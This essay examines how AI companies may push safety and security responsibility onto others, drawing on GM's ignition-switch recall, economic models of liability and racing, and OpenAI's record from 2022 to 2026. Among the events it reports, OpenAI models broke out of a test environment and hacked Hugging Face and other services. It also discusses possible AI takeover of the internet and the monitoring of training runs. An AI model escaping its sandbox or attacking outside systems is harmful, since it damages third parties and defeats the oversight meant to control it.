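# Why AI companies may treat safety and security as someone else's problem, and whether other engineering fields did the same

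## What it means to treat safety as someone else's problem

Companies that build hazardous products usually divide the work of keeping them safe. Leadership (the executives and board members who set budgets, deadlines and priorities) decides what to build and when to ship it. Safety and security specialists look for what could go wrong, and they usually advise rather than decide. Some division is unavoidable, since no chief executive can inspect every part or every line of code. But it can fail when everyone with some power to act assumes the hazard is somebody else's job, and a danger that dozens of people know about goes unfixed for years.

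Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have accused its leadership of letting safety slip in roughly this way. The same question arises for every frontier AI company, meaning any company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Older industries have much longer records, and one of the fullest concerns General Motors (GM), the American carmaker, which took more than a decade to recall cars whose ignition switches turned too easily.

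### The General Motors ignition switch

An ignition switch has to hold the key in the "run" position while the car is moving. In GM's design, a small spring-loaded plunger provided the resistance, and the specification required at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque to turn the key out of "run". The supplier tested early versions of the part in 2001 and early 2002, and they repeatedly fell short. It warned that a fix could put pressure on other components, delay production and raise costs. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the switch, did not want to slow the schedule or compromise the electrical performance. He said he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM later admitted these facts in a settlement with federal prosecutors, who attached them to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). Fortune (2014) reported that DeGiorgio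 had set the minimum torque himself.

A driver's knee, or a heavy key ring on a rough road, could knock the key to "accessory" or "off". The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the module that fires the airbags lost power. GM put this ignition switch into the Saturn Ion, on sale from 2002, and the Chevrolet Cobalt, on sale from 2004. Complaints of stalling began almost immediately.

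GM's engineers knew about the stalls but treated them as a "customer satisfaction" problem, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), because they reasoned that a driver could still wrestle a stalled car to the side of the road. The label mattered because GM staff understood that cost should not count against a safety fix, whereas a convenience fix had to justify its price. Engineers opened an inquiry in November 2004 and closed it in March 2005 without action because they had found no remedy that made "an acceptable business case". GM also turned down a redesigned key head that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager argued unsuccessfully that a sudden loss of steering and brake assistance was a safety problem and that cost should not be a factor.

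Instead, GM wrote to its dealers in February 2005, asking them to have customers take unessential items off their key chains, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). GM's board had hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. That June, two executives in charge of safety drove a Cobalt and confirmed that a knee could switch it off. GM nonetheless told the press that it saw no safety issue. Later in 2005 it sent dealers a fuller bulletin, which offered a key insert to customers who complained. The manager who oversaw the wording kept out the word "stall" to avoid attracting the attention of the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Only about 430 customers ever received the insert.

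In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger for new cars, which cured the fault. He kept the old part number, against GM's normal practice, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without dismantling them. Cars already on the road kept the faulty switch. GM investigators later noticed that the airbag failures stopped in newer Cobalts but could not work out why. When they asked DeGiorgio about changes to the switch, he said there had been no significant ones. He has since maintained that he does not remember authorising the new part.

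People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures. Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, examined a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers. He found the key in the "accessory" position and concluded that this was why the airbags had not deployed. GM had a copy of Young's report in its files in 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switch recalled seeing it before 2014. They made the connection themselves in the spring of 2012, when a group of them visited a salvage yard and noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for a scale for weighing fish, so they could measure the force needed to turn the key.

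Another twenty months went by while the managers handling the matter waited for a complete explanation, an affordable fix and enough spare parts before telling NHTSA anything. In April 2013 a lawyer suing over a death in Georgia confronted DeGiorgio with X-rays of an old switch and a new one. GM announced the first recall on 7 February 2014 and by the end of March had extended it to about 2.2 million cars in the United States, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014).

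Death counts vary widely. GM acknowledged 15, all in crashes where the switch may have kept a front airbag from inflating. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reported 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries, while Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* (2015) reported at least 169 deaths. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law allowed for a related series of violations. In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor, and in return prosecutors deferred charges of wire fraud and of concealing the defect from NHTSA. Prosecutors had to use those general statutes because Congress had never made it a crime to fail to disclose a known safety defect. They charged no individual employees when they announced the deal.

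### The nod, the salute and the committees

Valukas told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and found failures throughout GM. Witnesses described a "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting nods agreement to a plan, then leaves and does nothing, and a "GM salute", in which a person crosses their arms and points outward at others. Valukas called this "a troubling disavowal of responsibility made possible by a proliferation of committees", in a passage that appeared in The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. He wrote that the ignition switch had passed through an "astonishing number" of committees, as quoted in *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. He had great difficulty identifying anyone who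 had made a decision.

*Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) quotes his central finding: "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." Employees had also recited two slogans to him, that cost is irrelevant when safety is at issue and that "cost is everything". GM's internal accounting suggests that the second had more influence. An engineer who wanted a change that affected other vehicles became responsible for the extra cost in those vehicles too, so anyone who raised a problem with a shared part could end up having to justify a much larger cost.

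Valukas also offered a simpler explanation, that the engineers did not understand their own cars. Those who looked into the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags shut off along with the engine, and he thought this mistake led to the haggling over cost. His explanation is plausible for the early years but does not fit the later ones well. In early 2010 GM recalled Cobalts over an unrelated steering fault and accepted that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. The ignition switch caused the same loss, but GM did not act on it. From the spring of 2012 some engineers, managers and lawyers also knew about the airbags, and they still kept the matter out of the formal recall process.

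Not everyone accepted Valukas as a neutral judge. In the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014), the consumer group's director, Clarence Ditlow, called the investigation a whitewash that blamed engineers, lawyers and middle managers. His most specific complaint was that GM already had a longer-plunger design in 2001, and that Valukas's team interviewed nobody about why the company chose the short one. Valukas's law firm also later represented GM in the 2015 settlement. GM admitted in that settlement that it had failed to disclose the defect to its regulator and had misled consumers about the safety of the cars, which makes Valukas's finding of no cover-up harder to accept. His evidence about committees and inaction is better supported, because GM's admissions to the U.S. Department of Justice describe much the same sequence of inquiries opened and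 closed.

The reforms changed both GM's staff and its structure. Mary Barra, who had become chief executive in January 2014, listed the company's changes at a hearing that June (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). Fifteen people had left the company. GM had created the post of vice president for global vehicle safety, added 35 safety investigators and started a "Speak Up For Safety" programme to reward employees who report hazards. NHTSA's order barred GM from postponing a recall decision on the grounds that it had not yet found the cause or the remedy. It also required GM to make sure that its safety organisation could quickly reach the people with authority to order a recall. Most of the order ran for three years, but NHTSA gave these two duties no end date.

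### Down, sideways and outward

Responsibility for the switch moved in three directions, and the same three are worth looking for elsewhere.

Responsibility for safety moved down from leadership to specialists and engineers. Jennings and Trautman relate that in 2004 a GM vice president told staff to treat every issue as a potential defect and to "stand in front of the train". In the same period, leadership was cutting engineering jobs and giving more duties to design release engineers such as DeGiorgio, so they had less and less time to follow that instruction. The AI equivalent would be a chief executive who announces a release date and leaves a small testing team to make the model safe by then.

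Responsibility for safety moved from one team or committee to another. In July 2012 a newly hired GM lawyer asked colleagues why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. They said the engineers were looking into it, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. The following year the engineer running the investigation understood that he should put it on hold while an outside expert, hired for a lawsuit, studied the ignition switch. Each of these people could point to somebody else who was working on the problem. In an AI company, the product team might assume that the safety team has tested a new agent when the safety team has tested only the model inside it.

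Responsibility also moved to people outside GM. The company relied on dealers to tell customers to lighten their key rings. GM staff also worked to persuade NHTSA that stalling was not necessarily a safety defect, and the regulator agreed that it was not always one. In the worst example, the driver of a Saturn Ion pleaded guilty to negligent homicide after a November 2004 crash in which the airbags failed to deploy and a passenger died. An AI developer likewise shifts responsibility to customers when it sells an agent that can delete files and relies on the terms of use to make them supervise it.

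A manufacturer can push responsibility onto its suppliers, but in this case the supplier tested the part, reported the failure and followed GM's instructions.

Each of these movements can be reasonable, because specialists know things that executives do not, and some hazards appear only when a particular customer uses the product. A hospital that uses an AI model, for example, can see patients whom the developer never will. The movement becomes a problem when the recipient lacks the information or the authority to deal with the hazard. A Cobalt owner could take a bottle opener off her key ring, but she had no way of knowing that her airbags depended on it.

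### Who gets the blame and who can decide

GM's safety director could not order a recall. Under GM's procedures, only a committee of three vice presidents could decide that a safety defect existed, and without its decision no employee, including the safety director, had authority to report one to NHTSA. The switch first came before those vice presidents on 17 December 2013, and they asked for further study. Like GM's safety director, specialist staff are ordinarily expected to answer for safety even though someone else makes the decision.

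This does not make the specialists blameless. The safety director and several colleagues discussed the switch "offline" for more than a year when they could have raised it through the formal channel. DeGiorgio had real power in 2002 and used it to approve a bad part. By 2005 his position had changed. According to Jennings and Trautman, he asked a GM safety committee to change the switch, and the committee refused. He told an interviewer "I did my job" after he lost that job in 2014.

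The people GM dismissed included a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior lawyer. But at the hearing before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, members of Congress objected that nobody in high leadership had answered for the way the company worked. Diana DeGette, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the vehicle safety staff had reported up to Barra from 2011, when Barra ran global product development. Valukas found that Barra and the other top executives did not learn of the switch problem until December 2013. DeGette called that ignorance alarming. That seems right, because although executives can't ignore a hazard they never hear about, they do decide how bad news reaches them.

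The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson proposed judging each person by what they contributed, what they knew and what they could have done differently. He rejected blaming whoever sits at the top, because that person may have had no part in the decision, and blaming the whole organisation, because that leaves no particular person answerable. Under his approach, the GM engineer who approved the part, the manager who struck out "stall" and the vice presidents who asked for more study are separate cases, with a different answer for each.

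Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Many hands are involved in a software system because many teams, often in several companies, write its parts. Nissenbaum added three obstacles to accountability that carmakers face less often: programmers regard bugs as inevitable, users blame "the computer", and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for what the products do. One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. All of this applies to AI companies with little change.

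AI companies have to deal with both safety and security, a distinction that hardly mattered for the switch. Safety means preventing harm that a system causes through failure or unwanted behaviour. Security means protecting systems, data and models against people or programs that attack or steal them. The Cobalt had a safety problem, since nobody was attacking it. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is also a safety failure, while a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) exploits a security failure. If an AI agent breaks into another company's server during a test, the same event is a safety failure for its developer and a security failure for the server's owner. When separate teams handle safety and security, each has an excuse to wait for the other.

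### What would count as evidence

Two claims need separate tests. The narrower one is that AI company leaders leave safety and security to staff, teams or outsiders who lack the authority to act on what they find. Dated records showing that executives received warnings and left the launch plan unchanged would support this claim, as would a safety team losing promised staff or computing power as a deadline approaches.

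One sign that a company does not treat safety as someone else's problem would be that its leaders accept losses for it, for instance by postponing a launch at the specialists' request while a competitor goes ahead. Another would be stop authority, the power to halt a launch, test or release without the consent of those responsible for the schedule, provided that somebody has used it. A published policy is weak evidence. GM had a well-documented recall process, and in October 2012 its staff described that process to NHTSA as methodical and efficient, although the defective ignition switch had not been put through it. Complaints from people who have resigned also need care, because leaders can consider a warning, reject it on the merits and turn out to be right, and the person who raised it may still remember that nobody listened.

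The broader claim, that the same pattern recurs across engineering, is hard to test because the evidence comes from disasters. Investigators can nearly always find a memo that somebody ignored before a disaster, but nobody looks for similar memos at a carmaker whose switches worked. The claim would be stronger if the pattern also appeared in very different kinds of organisation, including public agencies with no shareholders, and especially if harm fell after authority moved to the people who understood the hazard. It would be weaker if companies with just as many committees had ordinary safety records, or if accidents were as common where leadership took direct charge of safety. GM cannot settle this alone, because it is one company and its trouble began with a single engineer's decision that the people investigating the Cobalt did not learn about until 2013.

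## What executives gain and lose by spending on safety

A safety check costs money and delays a release, and both effects show up in somebody's budget. The benefit is harder to see because it is an accident that never happens, and most of the victims would have been outside the company. GM's engineers had to justify every extra dollar spent on the ignition switch, while drivers bore most of the danger of leaving it unchanged. Under these conditions, even a careful, well-informed executive can spend too little on safety. Economists have described several of the reasons precisely enough to quantify them and to identify where they stop applying.

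### Who pays for the damage

A company that causes more damage than it can pay for goes bankrupt, and its victims bear the rest. Lawyers call such a company "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this prospect changes behaviour before any accident. In one example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 exactly like one that would cost $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

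This reasoning gives a test for any single precaution. Let c be its cost, including the cost of delay, and let d be the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident. L is the damage the accident would do, and A is the most that courts, regulators and customers can make the company lose. The precaution is worth its cost to society when

d × L > c

and worth its cost to the company only when

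d × min(L, A) > c

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. If A is at least as large as L, the two tests agree. If A is smaller, there are precautions that society would want and the company would turn down. The damage above A is an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people other than those who make it.

Suppose a safety check costs $50 million, counting the delay, and cuts the yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $20 billion of damage. The check prevents $200 million a year in expected harm (1% of $20 billion), which is four times its cost. But a company that can lose only $3 billion saves $30 million, less than the check costs, so it skips the check. It would break even if it had $5 billion to lose.

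Shavell pointed out that such companies also enter businesses they ought to stay out of. His example was an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the utility has only $100 million in assets. In the worked example, the company that skips the check expects to pay out 2% of $3 billion, or $60 million a year, so any product that earns more than that looks profitable. But even with the check, the product costs society $250 million a year: $50 million for the check and $200 million in remaining expected harm. If earnings roughly reflect the product's value to its users, a product that earns between $60 million and $250 million a year benefits the company but causes a net loss to society.

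These sums assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell showed that this gives a poor company a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so frees it from liability altogether. If a court would count the check as proper care, the $3 billion company can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, or skip it and expect to lose $60 million. It now runs the check, and the break-even falls to $2.5 billion. But a court must know what proper care was, which is hard to settle in a field whose methods change every few months. A negligence rule also does nothing about the harm a company may still cause when it takes proper care and goes ahead.

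The leading AI companies are worth far more than $3 billion and could pay for a $20 billion accident if courts made them. But bankruptcy is only one limit on A. Victims also have to show who harmed them, and statutes cap penalties, as the law capped NHTSA's fine on GM. An AI accident could also cost more than $20 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which even a very rich company might be unable to pay.

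### What a manager can show for it

Liability falls on the company as a whole, but the people inside it respond to whatever their own pay and promotion depend on, and a release date is much easier to check than an avoided accident. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Its leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher gave her class the test answers to try to improve her own performance rating.

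In a simple version of their model, the employer pays

w = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

where b is a fixed salary, x₁ is the measured result on one task (delivering on time, say), x₂ is the measured result on another (safety), and a₁ and a₂ are the rewards for each unit. Both tasks draw on the same limited attention. If an hour's work adds equally to either result, the employee will divide the hours between them only if a₁ and a₂ are equal. When nobody can measure x₂, the employer has no way to reward it, and every increase in a₁ draws attention away from safety.

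Rare accidents are close to unmeasurable in this sense. In the worked example, a manager who runs the check every year has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, and one who never runs it has an 82% chance. An observer could almost never tell them apart by their results, although the careless manager has exposed society to much more expected harm. The careless manager has also shipped earlier and spent half a billion dollars less.

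Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be best even when one task can be measured well, because a bonus for that task would draw effort away from the rest of the job. A board could therefore encourage safety just by rewarding launch dates less heavily. Rewarding a safety statistic can also be dangerous if the statistic misses the hazard that matters, as bonuses in the oil industry later showed.

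Their other remedy was to put the measurable tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. AI companies do something like this when they give product managers launch targets and put safety researchers on separate teams. This protects the researchers' attention, since they have no launch to rush. But the model covers only how people divide their effort and leaves out who can overrule whom. If the product manager also sets the release date, the only person who can act on a researcher's bad news may miss a launch target by doing so. The manager is then under production pressure, the push to deliver on time and within budget, which makes safety work look like delay.

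OpenAI has published some of what it loses by spending on safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold as of 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody can produce a matching figure for the break-ins that the monitoring will prevent. OpenAI had previously monitored the runs it considered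 riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools, and it extended the monitoring after the break-in made the danger clear.

### When a rival is close behind

A two-week delay hurts a company more if a competitor can use the time to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak research by cutting precautions. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth zero to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others. The quantity e, called enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success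 is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. On the other side, it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its system is now slightly more likely to fail. The two effects balance when

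s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety, s = 1, if the formula gives more than that. Extra teams lower s because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, so it gives up less by cutting them. Enmity lowers s as well. A larger µ raises it, since corner-cutting gains little when skill decides the race.

Knowledge usually makes things worse. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

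| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival just behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. But adding teams can still reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. If enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

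The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies sell competing products side by side and can fall a few months behind without losing everything. The model's most useful feature is that a disaster wipes out the gains of the team that caused it, so no team is judgment proof in Shavell's sense, yet the teams still cut safety. Making AI companies pay for all the harm they cause would therefore leave some of the pressure to cut safety in place.

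### What might make a company careful anyway

Reputation also gives companies a reason to spend on safety, because lost customers and a falling share price count towards A just as court damages do. The $3 billion company would therefore run the check if it also expected an accident to cost it more than $2 billion in business. This explains OpenAI's conduct in August better than a narrow calculation about lawsuits does. Amodei described the economic damage from the Hugging Face incident as minimal, yet OpenAI accepted an expensive delay. It may have feared for its reputation, expected regulation, or worried about what the next incident would do. Any of these motives would count against the idea that companies care only about what a court can take from them. But reputation works best as an incentive after a visible failure with a clear culprit, and it gives much less protection against a hazard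 that has not yet hurt anyone.

Customers will also pay for safety, especially when they are at risk themselves. A bank wants an AI agent that doesn't delete its records, and it can switch to another supplier to get one. It has much less reason to pay extra so that the same agent doesn't damage a stranger's server. The July break-ins happened during OpenAI's own testing, before any customer could have demanded a safer product.

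Insurance could close the gap, but the companies that most need it have the least reason to buy it. Shavell observed that if the person with $30,000 takes out a $100,000 policy, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses he would never have borne. A government can make the policy compulsory. In the worked example, full cover at a fair price costs $400 million a year without the check and $200 million with it, so a company whose insurer can see the check saves $200 million by spending $50 million. If the insurer can't see it, the premium is the same either way, and the company loses even the $30 million incentive it had before. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) again found that compulsory insurance tends to help when insurers can observe care and weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot. An insurer could probably confirm that an AI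 company's monitoring software is switched on, but it would be much harder to judge whether managers act on the alerts.

Founders usually hold large blocks of shares, so an accident could ruin them financially. Their shares tie their interests to the company's, which encourages safety only to the extent that the company itself pays for the harm. In the very worst accidents, founders would die along with everyone else, a loss that bankruptcy could not limit. This raises the question of why anyone who believed in such a danger would carry on.

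*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that incentives explain only part of executives' behavior. Elon Musk does fit the incentive explanation. He warned about AI for years before starting an AI company, and in 2025 he said that it was happening with or without him, so "you can either be a spectator or a participant". For most of the others, the companion gives more weight to optimism, growing used to enormous risks, and beliefs that people hold in the abstract without really feeling them. It notes that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong with AI at between 10% and 25%.

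The psychological part is guesswork, as the companion says, although it draws on conversations with many of the people concerned. It is still a serious alternative to the liability account because it predicts the same behaviour. An executive whose company would have to pay the full $20 billion might believe the check cuts the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% when the true figures are ten times higher. The check would then appear to save only $20 million, so the company would skip it. Stricter liability would not change that decision much, but an outsider with a better estimate of the risk and the power to require the check would.

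### Racing to the top, and asking rivals to slow down

Some leaders argue that a careful company can make its rivals more careful too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He concedes that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

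The race model gives a separate reason to want a careful company in front. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a company well ahead can be careful. But it has to get ahead first, and its precautions shrink as rivals catch up. The idea that a careful company should lead also benefits any company that wants to lead. Sincerity is hard to judge from an essay, and Amodei's statement that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead needs to be backed by dates and amounts from someone other than Anthropic.

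By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought it would be enough for careful companies to set an example. He blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" and proposed three steps to slow the improvement of AI models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. He wrote that the second would need government support because the law makes some forms of coordination between competitors difficult. In November he added an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and the pace of AI progress in general.

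OpenAI's leaders took a similar position. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They called their refusal to surrender human control "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", as quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according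 to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

These statements come close to the race model's account of the problem, and they come from people who know the pressure first hand. They are also convenient, because an executive who says nobody can slow down alone shifts part of the responsibility to rivals and governments, much as GM shifted part of it to dealers and drivers. OpenAI's own pauses suggest that a company can stop for a while by itself and survive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slower one. A general slowdown does tend to keep the leading company ahead, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". That is a good reason not to let the leading company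 write the terms, but it doesn't make Amodei insincere, and OpenAI, which Karpf thought was losing to Anthropic, later asked for limits too.

Such limits are difficult to write in any case. Pachocki suggested measuring models by perplexity, which records how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and offered to collaborate, but pointed out that perplexity leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, as The Rupture Brief reported. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem again, with companies in place of employees,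 because companies that are limited only on what can be measured will put their effort into the rest. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated from models with downloadable weights that capability at a fixed perplexity still rises about 52% as fast as it does at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thought far from certain, a cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress.

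Pachocki acknowledged that publishing such figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the race model, that clearer picture usually raises the risk, but the model assumes that each team acts alone. Armstrong and his colleagues also recommended agreements that would let the teams stop undercutting one another, and warned that secrecy makes it harder to build the necessary trust. Whether openness helps therefore depends on whether an agreement follows and whether outsiders can check that companies keep to it. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either of OpenAI's November essays.

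Anthropic has proposed publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect these numbers to change if companies coordinated on pacing. In saying so, Anthropic admits that competition affects how it works now. If embedded evaluators recorded the same figures before and after a pacing agreement, they would have a rare direct measurement of that effect.

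## OpenAI, 2022 to 2026: staff warnings and management decisions

By November 2026 OpenAI's leaders were asking the whole industry to accept limits. Some of their employees had been urging them to take more care since before ChatGPT existed. Much of what outsiders know about those warnings comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. But other employees resigned and publicly explained why, and in August 2026 OpenAI confirmed several of the most important facts.

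### Who could read the code

The first warnings were about security. Before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, some employees complained internally that an outsider, even a foreign government, could steal sensitive information about OpenAI's technology with relative ease. Five unnamed people described the complaints to Reuters, whose story AsiaOne ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, and anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, two commercial services for sharing code and messages.

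Many software companies keep their code in one place so that engineers can quickly reuse and change each other's work, but one dishonest employee or stolen password can then expose a great deal. The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. Those measures would limit what a thief could gain, but the reply doesn't contradict the complaint about broad access.

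The five people also said that employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some became convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. At General Motors, Valukas found that the top executives did not hear about the ignition switch until December 2013. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI's leaders can't claim that they were similarly unaware.

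Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and board that April but did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no ties to a government, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The breach became public in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two unnamed people. That same week an engineer pointed out that the ChatGPT app for Mac was storing users' conversations unencrypted. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had since fixed the problem.

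After the forum breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, sent the directors a memo calling for stronger measures to stop China and other countries from stealing the company's secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, and he and the company disagree about why. According to CryptoSlate, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that OpenAI appreciated his concerns but disagreed with many of his claims, and that it had dealt with the breach and told the board before he joined. Her response addressed the breach but not the memo's broader concern, which was whether the company could keep a determined government out. Reuters' sources made much the same complaint in 2026. They are anonymous and may include Aschenbrenner or people close to him, so the two accounts may not be independent.

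Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, was less worried about the danger from insiders. In a New York Times interview that appeared in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), he said the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and accepted that hiring them came with some risks that it had to figure out. American law would have stopped OpenAI from rejecting people because of their nationality anyway. But a company that hires openly has more reason to restrict what each employee can see.

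### A fifth of the computing power

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up Superalignment, a separate team for the danger that a model itself might do harm. Led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, the team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to the work. Such researchers need computing power because they learn how large models behave by training and running them.

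OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, but the team lasted less than one. It got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised in April 2026. The two percentages may not be shares of the same total. A slow start would not have broken the promise, and a fifth of the 2023 supply would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. But growth in the total is a poor explanation on its own, because the total would have had to increase tenfold in ten months to turn 20% into 2%. Nor does it explain why the safety researchers were working on the oldest machines.

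Leike resigned in May 2024, the same month as Sutskever, and wrote that his team had at times struggled to get the computing power it needed. He had led the team and complained under his own name, so his statement supports the New Yorker's account better than another anonymous source would. He also accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported, and said he had long disagreed with its leadership. OpenAI dissolved the team, and within weeks Altman was leading a new safety committee.

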